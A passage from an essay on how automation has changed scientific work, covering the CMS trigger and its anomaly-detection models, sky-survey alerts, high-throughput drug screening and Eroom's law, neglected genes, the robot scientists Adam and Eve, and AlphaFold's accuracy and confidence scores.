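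Frigg and Reiss make a stronger case when they compare simulations with microscopes, and this comparison matters more to the argument from instruments. Humphreys himself had drawn a similar one in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*. Thagard, reviewing the book, sums up the idea by saying that computation adds to human calculation as instruments add to observation. People learned to trust microscopes by testing them on things they already understood, and modellers test simulations in much the same way. They run the program on cases that have exact solutions, divide space and time more finely to see whether the answer settles, and compare parts of the output with experiments. But people mostly simulate what they can neither solve nor observe, so these checks are weakest where simulation is most useful.

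Essential opacity therefore meant that scientists could no longer follow the computation, but they still chose what to simulate and judged the results. This is consistent with Humphreys's argument, which he restricted to the hybrid scenario, where people still take part. He found the automated scenario more interesting philosophically, but expected the hybrid one to last for the near term. In 2009, neither side was discussing a machine that chooses problems as well as solving them.

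### The trigger at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes bunches of protons together inside several detectors. One of these, CMS, has a trigger, a system of electronics and software that chooses which events to keep and discards the rest, nearly all of them, before anyone can look. An event is whatever the detector registers when two bunches cross. At the peak rate of 2025, about 30 million crossings happened every second, each with about 60 overlapping proton collisions. CMS cannot store or analyse all of that, and the processes that physicists care about are rare anyway.

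Trocino (2025), in *Overview of the trigger and DAQ systems in CMS*, gives the rates at each of the two stages.

| Stage | Events in per second | Events out per second | Time for each event | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, in custom electronics | about 30 million | at most 110,000 or so | under 4 millionths of a second | coarse readings from part of the detector |
| High level, in software on about 220 computers | about 110,000 | about 7,000 in full, plus 30,000 in reduced form | about 0.4 seconds on average | readings from the whole detector |

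CMS keeps about one event in 4,300 in full. It also keeps reduced records, which contain only what the software reconstructed as the data came in. These take up about 10 kilobytes each, compared with roughly a megabyte for a full record.

Level 1 uses readings only from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and the detectors for muons, which are heavy relatives of the electron. From these it builds rough candidates for particles and for jets, which are sprays of particles. It then checks the candidates against a list of conditions called the menu, such as two muons above a certain momentum or a large total energy. An event that meets any active condition can go through, and the detector then reads out all its data for the second stage. There the software reconstructs the event much more carefully, running quick tests first so that it can drop hopeless cases early, and applies a second menu.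 CERN's *The CMS Trigger System for Run 3* reports several hundred algorithms in the Level 1 menu and about 600 in the second menu in 2022 and 2023.

Physicists write both menus and revise them as their interests change. For the LHC's third run, which began in 2022, they added conditions for particles that travel some distance before they decay, because many theories predict such particles and the old menu tended to miss them. They also added a calculation on groups of three muons to look for a rare decay of the tau, another relative of the electron. All the conditions have to share the 110,000 places, so physicists negotiate how much of the data each area of physics should get.

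The trigger took over part of data collection, keeping only events that met criteria people had set in advance. The effect is harsher than in astronomy, where a researcher can go back to an old photographic plate with a new question. According to *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026), events that the trigger rejects cannot be recovered, so a trigger menu built only around expected signals limits every later analysis.

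CMS has ways to reduce this problem. It records a small sample of events without regard to their content, called zero-bias data, which shows physicists what ordinary rejected events look like. The sample would almost certainly miss something that occurs once in a trillion events. The reduced records help more, because they let physicists accept far weaker signals. By saving data this way, CMS made the first observation of a particle called the eta meson decaying into four muons, using the same collider and detector.

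### Triggers that look for the unusual

Since 2024 CMS has also run triggers that have no list of expected signals. AXOL1TL went into service in May 2024 and a companion called CICADA that October, according to a talk by Pearkes (2025). Both are models trained on zero-bias data to learn the patterns of ordinary events, and they keep the events that fit those patterns worst.

AXOL1TL is an autoencoder, a program in which one half, the encoder, compresses a description of an event into a few numbers and the other half tries to rebuild the description from them. The description consists of the momentum and direction of the muons, electrons, photons and jets that Level 1 has found, together with any momentum that seems to be missing. After training on ordinary events, the program rebuilds them well and strange events badly. To save time, the 2024 version used only the encoder and scored an event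 by how far its compressed numbers lay from the typical range. The 2025 version, described in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026), measures the rebuilding error itself, as the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt values.

CICADA does something similar with an image of the energy in the calorimeters, before Level 1 has identified any particles. Its designers trained a large autoencoder, then trained a smaller model to reproduce the autoencoder's scores, because only the smaller one would fit in the electronics. Each trigger computes a score in 50 to 80 billionths of a second.

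The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two triggers selected more than four billion events in 2024. Almost 740 million of these would otherwise have been lost because no other Level 1 algorithm selected them. As a check, the physicists looked at pairs of muons in the events from AXOL1TL and found clear signs of two well-known particles, the J/psi and the Z boson, though the program had been given no information about either. The rarer Z stood out more, as expected if the score measures how unusual an event is.

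These results show that the triggers work, but not yet that they find anything new. Searches of the data for unknown particles are still to come. Both triggers tend to select events with many particles and a lot of energy, most of which the ordinary menu already collects. One event that only AXOL1TL selected, in a test in May 2023, contained 12 jets. The CMS Collaboration says that the choices of training data, inputs and design all introduce some bias, and that the scores shift when the collider or the detector changes, so people have to monitor and retrain the models.

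AXOL1TL nevertheless changes how the criterion for keeping events is set. A physicist can read a conventional condition in the menu and say why an event passed. With AXOL1TL, physicists choose the model's inputs, its training events and how many events it may keep, but the training determines what counts as unusual, a standard that nobody wrote down or can fully state in words. Physicists can still turn the trigger off, tighten its threshold or ignore its events, and it has only a limited share of the Level 1 places.

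Some physicists also want to automate the running of the trigger menu. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) describes programs that adjust thresholds during data-taking and divide capacity among several triggers, instead of leaving the menu fixed. The physicists tested them on simulations and on public CMS data, using a simplified menu that included an anomaly trigger. Such programs would make trade-offs that physicists now negotiate among themselves, but physicists would still set the goals for physics and computing use.

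None of these triggers is selecting collisions at present, because CERN shut the LHC down in mid-2026 for an upgrade. It plans to restart the collider in 2030 (Conover 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*). Level 1 should then pass 500,000 events a second, and later 750,000. CMS also plans to save a coarse record of every event before Level 1 rejects any, and has run a trial version since 2024. A physicist with a new idea could then search events that the menu had excluded, though only in coarse detail.

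### Surveys that send alerts

Automated sky surveys also use software to sort observations, but they keep the images. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which began in 2000 in New Mexico, photographed a large part of the sky. Software then chose which galaxies to observe in more detail, using rules about brightness and size that astronomers had written. For years, technicians plugged optical fibres by hand into metal plates with one hole for each chosen object. In 2018, the Zwicky Transient Facility in California began sending out a public alert whenever it detected a change in the sky.

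The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, does this on a much larger scale. Its 8.4-metre telescope and 3,200-megapixel camera can cover the visible southern sky every few nights, and its main survey is to last ten years. Software subtracts an older reference image of the same patch of sky from each new image. Whatever remains may be something that has moved, brightened, faded or appeared. The system issues an alert for any difference at least five times the noise level. The designers aimed to issue alerts within about a minute of each exposure and planned for as many as ten million a night.

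No astronomer could read all the alerts, so they go to several independent teams called brokers. The brokers' software compares each alert with existing catalogues and estimates its source, such as an exploding star, an asteroid or a variable star. Astronomers then write filters that pick out the kinds they study, and decide which to follow up with other telescopes. The threshold for an alert, five times the noise, is simpler than the CMS menu and much less selective about subject. Because the observatory also keeps its images, anyone who later thinks of a new kind of object can search for it in the old data.

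A program also chooses where the Rubin telescope points next, based on the weather, the Moon and how long ago it last visited each part of the sky. At earlier telescopes, observers made these decisions each night from a cage inside the telescope. Astronomers argued for years about how often to revisit each area and how to divide the time among different kinds of science, and a committee turned those arguments into the goals that the program follows. Rubin automates data collection, the choice of each target and a first sorting of the results, all using criteria set by people.

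The survey depends less on people than an observatory that works through proposals one by one does. The survey and its alerts would continue for as long as funders paid and staff kept the machinery running, even if nobody read the alerts.

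## Automated screening and robot scientists, 1990s to 2015

Sky surveys and particle detectors automated observation. During the 1990s drug companies also automated experiments, using robots to test one chemical compound after another for an effect on a disease. A few laboratories later built robots that chose which tests to run, and one of these robots also proposed the hypotheses it tested.

### From target to assay

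High-throughput screening uses robots to test very large numbers of chemical compounds against a biological target. Scientists first choose the target, usually a protein that a disease depends on. For malaria, one such protein is dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the parasite needs to make DNA. A compound that blocks the parasite's DHFR but not the human version might make a good medicine.

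Scientists then need an assay, a test that turns a compound's effect on the target into a number a machine can read. The assay has to be cheap and quick because the robot repeats it for every compound in the laboratory's collection, called a library. Libraries range from tens of thousands of compounds to millions, according to *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015). *Reduced Maintenance DNA Methylation Thresholds Enable Sensitive Reporter Assays* (2026) describes a typical routine. A dispenser put 1,000 living cells into each of the 384 wells of a plastic plate, and a robot added ten billionths of a litre of compound to each well. After 72 hours, an instrument measured how brightly the wells glowed. The researchers ran a control plate after every eight test plates to check that the readings had not drifted.

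Before they start, chemists check that the assay can tell an active compound from an inactive one. They measure positive controls, which should give the signal they are looking for, and negative controls, which should not, and then calculate

Z′ = 1 − 3(s_p + s_n) / |m_p − m_n|

Here m_p and m_n are the mean readings of the positive and negative controls, and s_p and s_n are their standard deviations, which measure how much the readings scatter. Suppose the positive controls average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the negative controls 10 with a standard deviation of 4. Then Z′ = 1 − 3(5 + 4)/90 = 0.7. Nearly all the positive readings lie above 85 and nearly all the negative ones below 22, and the gap between 22 and 85 is 70% of the distance between the two means. If both standard deviations doubled, Z′ would fall to 0.4. By the usual convention, set out in *Facile high-throughput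 forward chemical genetic screening*, an assay with a Z′ above 0.5 is excellent and one with a Z′ below 0 is unacceptable.

Z′ depends only on the controls, so an assay could score 0.9 and still be unrelated to whether a compound would help a patient.

### Where to draw the line

The robot produces a reading for every compound, and someone has to decide how strong a reading counts as a hit. Suppose a library of one million compounds contains 1,000 that act on the target. If the assay catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, chemists receive 900 real hits and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8% of the hits are real, although the assay correctly rejects 99% of the inactive compounds.

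Moving the threshold changes the list a lot. The table assumes that readings of active and inactive compounds follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | False alarms among inactive compounds | Active compounds caught | Total hits | Share of hits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5% | 97.5% | about 50,900 | 2% |
| Middle | 1% | 90% | about 10,900 | 8% |
| Strict | 0.1% | 70% | about 1,700 | 41% |

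The strict threshold gives chemists a list with far fewer false positives, but it leaves out about 300 active compounds. The best choice depends on how many hits people can follow up and how much they mind missing an active compound.

Laboratories define a hit in different ways. A 2021 screen for drugs against the virus that causes COVID-19, described in *A drug repurposing screen identifies hepatitis C antivirals as inhibitors*, counted a compound as a hit if its reading was at least two standard deviations below the average for the whole library. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of readings fall that low by chance, so a million inactive compounds would still yield about 23,000 hits. In a 2020 screen against disease-causing amoebae, described in *Discovery of repurposing drug candidates for the treatment of diseases*, the researchers decided beforehand to follow up 2% of the library.

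Chemists then retest the hits, usually at several doses. If the errors were random, a second round with the same error rates would leave 810 of the 900 real hits and only about 100 false ones. But some false hits recur. A compound that glows by itself, for example, will always look active in an assay that measures light. Chemists therefore also use an assay that works on a different principle, for the same reason that Hacking's teacher photographed his platelets with two kinds of microscope.

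Chemists use the confirmed hits to fit a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR), a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. They make new compounds that the formula predicts will be active, test them and refit the formula. They repeat this until they have a lead, a compound that is active enough, looks safe enough and can still be improved.

In a conventional screen, the robot takes over data collection, as the telescope and the CMS trigger did, and people make the decisions before and after it. Chemists who later decide their threshold was wrong can retest the rejected compounds, which are kept in storage, whereas physicists at CMS cannot recover the collisions their trigger rejected.

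### Fewer drugs per dollar

Screening got much cheaper and faster, but drug research as a whole did not. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of roughly a hundredfold over sixty years. They named the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law about the steady improvement of computer chips.

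The fall in R&D productivity comes almost entirely from rising spending. The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010 and has since approved roughly twice as many, according to Scannell's later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Counting approvals is a crude measure, as Scannell admits, because a drug that transforms a disease counts the same as one that barely improves on its rivals. The recent recovery is also small compared with the earlier fall, and it partly reflects a shift to rare diseases, where each new drug has fewer eligible patients.

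The 2012 paper offered four explanations. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of effective older ones, regulators have become more cautious, and companies tend to add staff and money without much return. The fourth was a bias towards basic research and "brute force". According to the paper, companies overestimated how much it would help to know the molecular target and test huge numbers of compounds against it. Screening made the first steps of drug discovery more efficient without making a compound more likely to work in patients.

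The brute-force explanation cannot account for the start of the decline, which was already four decades old when high-throughput screening spread in the 1990s. At most, screening failed to reverse the decline and perhaps drew companies away from methods that worked better.

Scannell and Bosley (2016) later gave a mechanism for this in *When quality beats quantity*, which modelled drug discovery as a search for rare successes with imperfect tests. They measured a test's quality by the correlation between its results and those in patients, and found that raising this correlation by 0.1 can matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. As a simplified example, suppose the true value of compounds follows a bell curve and a company takes forward whichever compound scores highest on its test. Testing 1,000 compounds with a correlation of 0.5 will yield one that is on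 average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical compound, while testing 10,000 with a correlation of 0.4 will yield one that is only 1.5 standard deviations better.

Good tests also tend to become less useful once companies have used them to find drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted well what would work in people, so companies found effective drugs. The patents on those drugs have since expired, and cheap generic copies make further research in those areas unattractive. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and more than 90% now. Scannell thinks this is probably the most important cause of the decline. It leaves companies working on diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which laboratory tests predict poorly.

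Companies have little reason to improve those tests, because a patent protects a new compound but competitors can use what a better test reveals without paying for it. As of 2018, about 1,500 cancer drug candidates were in human trials based on results from laboratory models that, in Scannell's account, almost everyone involved considered inadequate. People still chose the aim in all these projects, but how they pursued it depended heavily on what they could patent and what their robots could measure.

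### Targets or whole cells

Phenotypic screening, the method that led Pharmacia to QPT-1, tests compounds on whole cells or organisms instead of against a chosen protein. In *How were new medicines discovered?*, David Swinney and Jason Anthony (2011) traced the origins of the 259 drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008. Of these, 75 were first in class, meaning they worked through a mechanism that no earlier drug had used, and 50 of the 75 were small molecules rather than large biological ones such as antibodies. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of the 50 and target-based work 17, although the industry had put most of its effort into target-based work. Swinney and Anthony suggested that this emphasis might help explain the industry's low productivity.

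Jörg Eder, Richard Sedrani and Christian Wiesmann of the drug company Novartis reached nearly the opposite result in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014). They extended the period to 2013 and found 113 first-in-class drugs, 78 of them from target-based work. They credited only eight to phenotypic screening and separately counted another 25 for which chemists had started from a compound with known effects.

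Which method looks better depends partly on definitions and partly on dates. A drug takes ten years or more to develop, so many of those approved around 2000 began before target-based screening was common. Neither study could count the failed projects. If companies started five times as many target-based projects as phenotypic ones, 17 target-based successes against 28 phenotypic ones would mean a much lower success rate for target-based screening, but nobody knows the actual ratio. The two studies are good evidence that the choice of method affects which drugs companies find, but only weak evidence about which method is better.

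### The genes that everyone studies

Ease of experiment also shapes basic biology. People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and automated instruments can now measure almost all of them at once, yet biologists write mostly about a small minority. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* that the 16% of these genes researchers had published on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

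To find out why, they combined data on human genes from 36 sources. They described each gene by 430 features that don't depend on how much it has been studied, such as its length, the amount of its RNA in various tissues and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Then they trained a program on 90% of the 12,948 genes with complete data, used it to predict the number of papers about each of the other genes, and repeated this with at least 400 random splits. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Using just 15 of the features gave a correlation of 0.61.

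Many of those 15 features affect how easy a gene is to study with older methods. For example, biologists can more easily detect and purify a protein that cells make in large amounts. A gene that is active in many tissues may also be more important, which could explain why it is studied more. The evidence partly supports this explanation, since the most studied genes are three to five times as likely to tolerate damage badly or to be linked to a human trait in genetic surveys. But the average attention that genes receive varies much more, about thirteenfold between the least and most studied.

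Research funding provides a better test of the two explanations. The program predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health had spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 facts about the genes' known links to diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and using the disease links alone gave 0.43. If funders had mainly followed known medical importance, the disease links should have predicted spending much better.

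Past research also helped the prediction, which improved to 0.75 when Stoeger and colleagues added the year of the first paper on each gene, and to 0.87 when they added the number of papers on the matching genes in animals such as mice and flies. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because interest in a human gene increases interest in its mouse counterpart, and vice versa. Careers and grants probably reinforce the pattern. Stoeger and colleagues found signs that junior scientists who study little-known genes face a greater career risk, and even grants meant for exploratory work went mostly to familiar genes. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) discusses a bandwagon effect, in which researchers gather around genes that their colleagues already consider important.

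Newer data show that neglected genes drop out between the experimental results and a paper's title or abstract. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 909 studies that used automated methods to survey the whole genome. In 148 of these, researchers measured gene activity and found changes in 18,295 genes. They mentioned 161 of those genes in their titles and abstracts, and the 161 were far better known than the rest. The 15 studies that switched off genes one by one found 9,268 hits, 18 of which appeared in a title or abstract. Later papers that cited the studies mostly stayed with well-known genes.

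The instruments did find the obscure genes, but the scientists left them out when they wrote up the results. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 proposed reasons for such choices and found that 33 were associated with them. The best predictors were how many papers a gene already had and whether a public repository stocked a plasmid (a ready-made piece of DNA) for working with it. Fear of being ignored is a poor reason to leave out less popular genes, because papers about them have tended to collect more citations since 2001, though genome-wide surveys get no measurable citation benefit from featuring them.

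The pattern persisted during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reported that researchers were passing over human genes that were not already well studied, even when genome-wide data had linked them to the disease.

This evidence complicates the argument from instruments but does not refute it. Biologists still chose their own questions after automation, and in principle they had more to choose from. But they kept choosing topics that were familiar and easy to work with, even when those were not the ones patients most needed them to study. People can therefore keep control of the questions after automation and still choose ones that serve human purposes badly. Whether AI tools narrow the range of topics further is now disputed.

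### Programs that propose hypotheses

In all these cases people supplied the hypotheses. Programs that could propose hypotheses are older than high-throughput screening. DENDRAL, which Joshua Lederberg, Edward Feigenbaum and others built at Stanford University from the 1960s, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks a molecule into pieces and weighs them. The program used rules supplied by chemists to search for a structure that would explain the pieces. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, inferred new rules from known structures and their spectra. Ross King's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* (Scientific American, 2011) reports that the researchers hoped to send such instruments to look for life on Mars with NASA's Viking mission, but the technology was not ready.

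DENDRAL interpreted data that people had collected. According to King, Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King's group, then at Aberystwyth University in Wales, combined data interpretation and equipment control in Adam.

The group first gave Adam's software a problem with known answers. Each of eight yeast strains lacked one gene needed to make certain amino acids, and the robot had to work out what the missing gene did by feeding the strains different nutrients. Nine nutrients, used singly or in pairs, gave 45 possible experiments per strain and 360 in all, which would have taken more than 180 days. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the group allowed only five rounds, or about ten days.

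The software therefore had to choose its experiments well. It gave every hypothesis a probability and every experiment a cost, and looked for the sequence that would eliminate all but one hypothesis at the lowest cost. If eight hypotheses are equally likely, for instance, a test that divides them four and four will always rule out four, while a test that singles out one will, seven times out of eight, rule out only that one. Costs also varied widely, with the most expensive nutrient costing over 900 times as much as the cheapest. King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, reported that this strategy matched human performance and cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

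### Adam's twenty hypotheses

Adam's next problem had no known answers. Biologists knew of enzymes that yeast must contain, because the reactions they drive take place, but did not know which genes carry the instructions for them. King's group calls these orphan enzymes. One of them, 2-aminoadipate transaminase, helps yeast make the amino acid lysine, and Adam dealt with it in these steps:

1. It looked for a gene that makes the same enzyme in another species and found one in the brown rat.
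2. It searched the yeast genome for genes whose proteins resemble the rat protein and found three. Each gave it a hypothesis, namely that this gene makes the missing enzyme.
3. From a model of yeast metabolism, it deduced that a strain without the gene should respond differently from normal yeast to certain added chemicals.
4. It took the right strains from a freezer, which held thousands of strains with one gene missing from each, and grew them with and without the chemicals, alongside normal yeast.
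5. It measured the growth of each culture by how much light passed through, at least every half hour for up to five days.
6. It used statistical software to judge whether the growth curves differed by more than chance would explain.

The robot scientist Adam could start about a thousand experiments a day. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that Adam proposed and tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, using more than 6.6 million measurements. The researchers then searched the literature on all 20 genes.

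| Outcome | Number of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| New to science, and Adam's experiments supported them | 12 |
| Correct, but researchers had already published evidence for them | 6 |
| New, but Adam's result was not statistically significant | 1 |
| Probably wrong | 1 |

In his 2011 article, King counts seven hypotheses as already known, but still counts 12 as new. Adam's evidence was indirect, since slower growth can have many causes. The group therefore purified the proteins from the three candidate genes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase and tested them by hand. All three catalyzed the enzyme's reaction. One of the three was among the six that the literature already supported, so direct tests support two of the 12 new findings and the other ten rest on Adam's growth curves. Adam had helped with what may be a 50-year-old puzzle, but in 2011 King knew of no outside scientists who had tried to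 reproduce the results.

### What people had written into Adam

King and colleagues list eight things they had to supply before Adam could start. These included a logical model of yeast metabolism with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, a database of genes and proteins, and separate programs to form hypotheses, deduce their consequences, plan experiments, run the robots and analyse the data. Biologists at the University of Cambridge helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. People also chose the question. Adam could only propose hypotheses of one form, that a particular gene makes a particular enzyme.

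Adam's mistakes followed from these inputs. Because its database was incomplete, Adam treated enzymes with known genes as orphans and proposed six hypotheses that published evidence already supported. Adam's hypothesis that a gene called BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase was probably wrong. The experiments matched Adam's prediction, but BCY1 helps to regulate metabolism, which could explain the results equally well. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, explain that Adam's model left out this kind of regulation. Adam therefore could not have reached the better explanation by running more experiments, and people found the problem by reading the literature.

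So much was built into Adam that one could doubt whether it really discovered anything. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 19th century that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. King and colleagues accept that Adam's findings were modest, but point out that nobody had known them. That is a fair answer to Lovelace, because a person can write down a method for finding something without knowing what it will find.

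The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams raised a different objection, that a machine might do normal science, which fills in an existing picture, but never the revolutionary kind that replaces it. Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009), in *Make way for robot scientists*, replied that scientific ability is a continuum that runs from Adam up to Darwin and Newton. They expected machines to move up it gradually, as chess programs had improved to world championship level. AI agents built on language models have since moved somewhat further, because they propose hypotheses in many fields and are not tied to one fixed form. The comparison with chess is weaker for the choice of questions, because the rules of chess define winning, while scientists have to decide which results are worth having. Adam took no part in that decision.

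Adam worked from hypothesis to interpretation within limits that people had set. It could run alone for a few days, but its hardware and software often broke down, so its developers advised having a technician nearby.

### Eve and the search for drugs

King's second robot, Eve, applied the same approach to drug screening. Williams and colleagues used it to look for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases that infect hundreds of millions of people and attract little commercial research. They wanted a compound that blocks the parasite's DHFR enzyme and spares the human version, so they made yeast strains in which the parasite's gene for DHFR replaced the yeast's own, and another strain with the human gene. Each strain glowed in its own colour, so Eve could grow them together in one well and see whether a compound slowed only the strains with the parasite's gene. Each new assay took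 about a month of one person's work and cost about $15,000.

Eve could screen a library in the ordinary way, compound by compound, and retest the hits at several doses. In a third mode, it used what it had learned to decide what to test next:

1. It screened a random part of the library.
2. It fitted a QSAR to the results, using a long list of yes-or-no facts about which chains of atoms each compound contains.
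3. It predicted the activity of the untested compounds, along with how uncertain each prediction was.
4. It picked a batch that combined high predicted activity with high uncertainty, so that it would follow promising leads and still explore unfamiliar chemistry.
5. It tested the batch, added the results and refitted the QSAR.

In the main demonstration, Eve screened 4,800 compounds and then ran three of these loops, choosing 96 compounds each time from the 9,600 that remained. Its hypotheses were numerical predictions that improved with each batch, so they can't be counted as confirmed or refuted the way Adam's can.

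Williams and colleagues tested whether the loops save money by simulating thousands of them, too many to run physically, using Eve's recorded results for a library of about 14,400 compounds. Their model counted the savings from compounds that Eve did not test, and subtracted the value of missed hits and the cost of the extra cycles. In one example with a malaria target, the best policy was to stop after testing between a third and a half of the library. The method accepts some missed hits in return for lower costs, and people decide how much a missed hit is worth.

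Eve's best-known finding is that TNP-470, an experimental cancer drug, blocks DHFR from *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. Test-tube measurements confirmed that blocking the human enzyme takes about 1,000 times as much of the drug. Researchers already knew that TNP-470 could kill a related malaria parasite by acting on a different protein, so only the second target was new. Eve made the finding by testing every compound in a library of about 1,600 known drugs and then retesting the hits, as an ordinary screening robot would, without using its learning loop.

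Williams and colleagues report that the only intellectual work people did was to engineer the assays and define the QSAR problem. People also kept the machine supplied and started some programs by hand between stages. The group chose diseases that the market neglects and that industrial screening had largely passed over. Eve was cheap and adaptable, which made this work easier to afford.

The group then proposed a robot that, once given a target, would build its own assay, screen a library of compounds and find leads without help. They conceded that early discovery accounts for a small part of a drug's cost, and that failures in the later stages are very hard to prevent because human biology is so complex. Those stages include clinical trials, which need patients who agree to take part and doctors willing to treat them.

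## Trained models as instruments or as colleagues, 2018 to 2025

King's robots worked from knowledge that biologists had written down, so when Adam went wrong, people could find the gap in its model of yeast. A trained model is a program that learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes out the rules it follows. The best-known example in science is AlphaFold, which Google's AI company DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. It earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists now use it for some of the work that once required X-raying protein crystals, so it is a good test of whether a trained model is one more instrument.

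### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, put the number of proteins with known shapes at around 100,000, against billions of known sequences. Their version of AlphaFold works roughly like this:

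1. Standard search software collects the sequences of related proteins and lines them up. It may also supply the known shapes of a few relatives.
2. The network looks for amino acids that change together. If two of them touch in the folded protein, an evolutionary change in one often goes with a change in the other.
3. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it over 48 rounds. The design favours tables that could describe a real object, in which the distances between any three points have to form a triangle.
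4. A second part of the network turns the table into positions in space for every atom except the hydrogens.
5. The output goes back in as input, for four passes in all.

The developers trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures found by experiment. They then used a trained version to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new version on both the archive and these predictions. The predictions made up three-quarters of the new version's training examples.

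Since 1994, protein modellers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have just found but not yet published. The first AlphaFold did far better than earlier programs in 2018, according to *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21* (2022). In 2020 the redesigned version had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold did much worse when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, or when a protein got its shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

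### What the confidence score means

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted surroundings of that amino acid would match an experimental structure. The actual match is calculated from the distances between the amino acid and all its neighbours within 15 ångströms. It is the average of the shares of those distances that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If an amino acid has 20 neighbours and the prediction gets 12, 16, 18 and 20 distances right at the four thresholds, the shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and the score is 82.5. pLDDT is AlphaFold's estimate of this score, made without the experimental structure.

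AlphaFold's confidence scores are accurate on average. Jumper and colleagues checked them on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data and found that a chain with a confidence score of 90 had an actual accuracy score of about 88.6. Individual chains varied around this trend, with a correlation of 0.76 between estimated and actual scores. The confidence score also measures only local accuracy. Two halves of a protein may each score 95 while the prediction places them wrongly relative to each other, so AlphaFold estimates that error separately.

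In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues published predicted structures for 98.5% of human proteins. Only 36% of the amino acids had a confidence score above 90 out of 100, and 42% scored below 70. Many of the low-scoring stretches probably have no fixed shape, and experiments would often miss them as well.

### Hypothesis or measurement

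Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) made the most careful early comparison of AlphaFold's predictions with experiment, in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. X-ray crystallography produces a map of where the electrons in a crystal are, and a crystallographer fits atoms into it. Terwilliger and colleagues compared 102 predictions with such maps, which they had built from X-ray data with AlphaFold's help and without the published structures. Any bias in the maps should therefore have favoured AlphaFold, but the published structures fitted much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions.

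They also measured how far each predicted position was from the published one. For comparison, they used pairs of structures of the same protein in two different crystals.

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Positions off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystals | 0.3 | 5% |

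About 7% of AlphaFold's predicted side chains, the parts that stick out from the backbone, clearly conflicted with the maps. The proportion was the same among the 733 amino acids that the original researchers had thought worth discussing in their papers.

These figures describe the 2021 model and are now out of date. That model left out drugs, ions and chemical modifications, so it couldn't have shown how zoliflodacin sits in the cut DNA. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, and was in routine use in 2026.

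Terwilliger and colleagues recommended treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses", and crystallographers often do. An X-ray detector records the brightness of the scattered rays but not their phase, meaning how their waves line up, and crystallographers need both to calculate an electron density map. They can borrow the phases from a similar structure, and *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) lists cases where a prediction worked for this after every known structure had failed. They can then use the X-ray data to find where the prediction was wrong.

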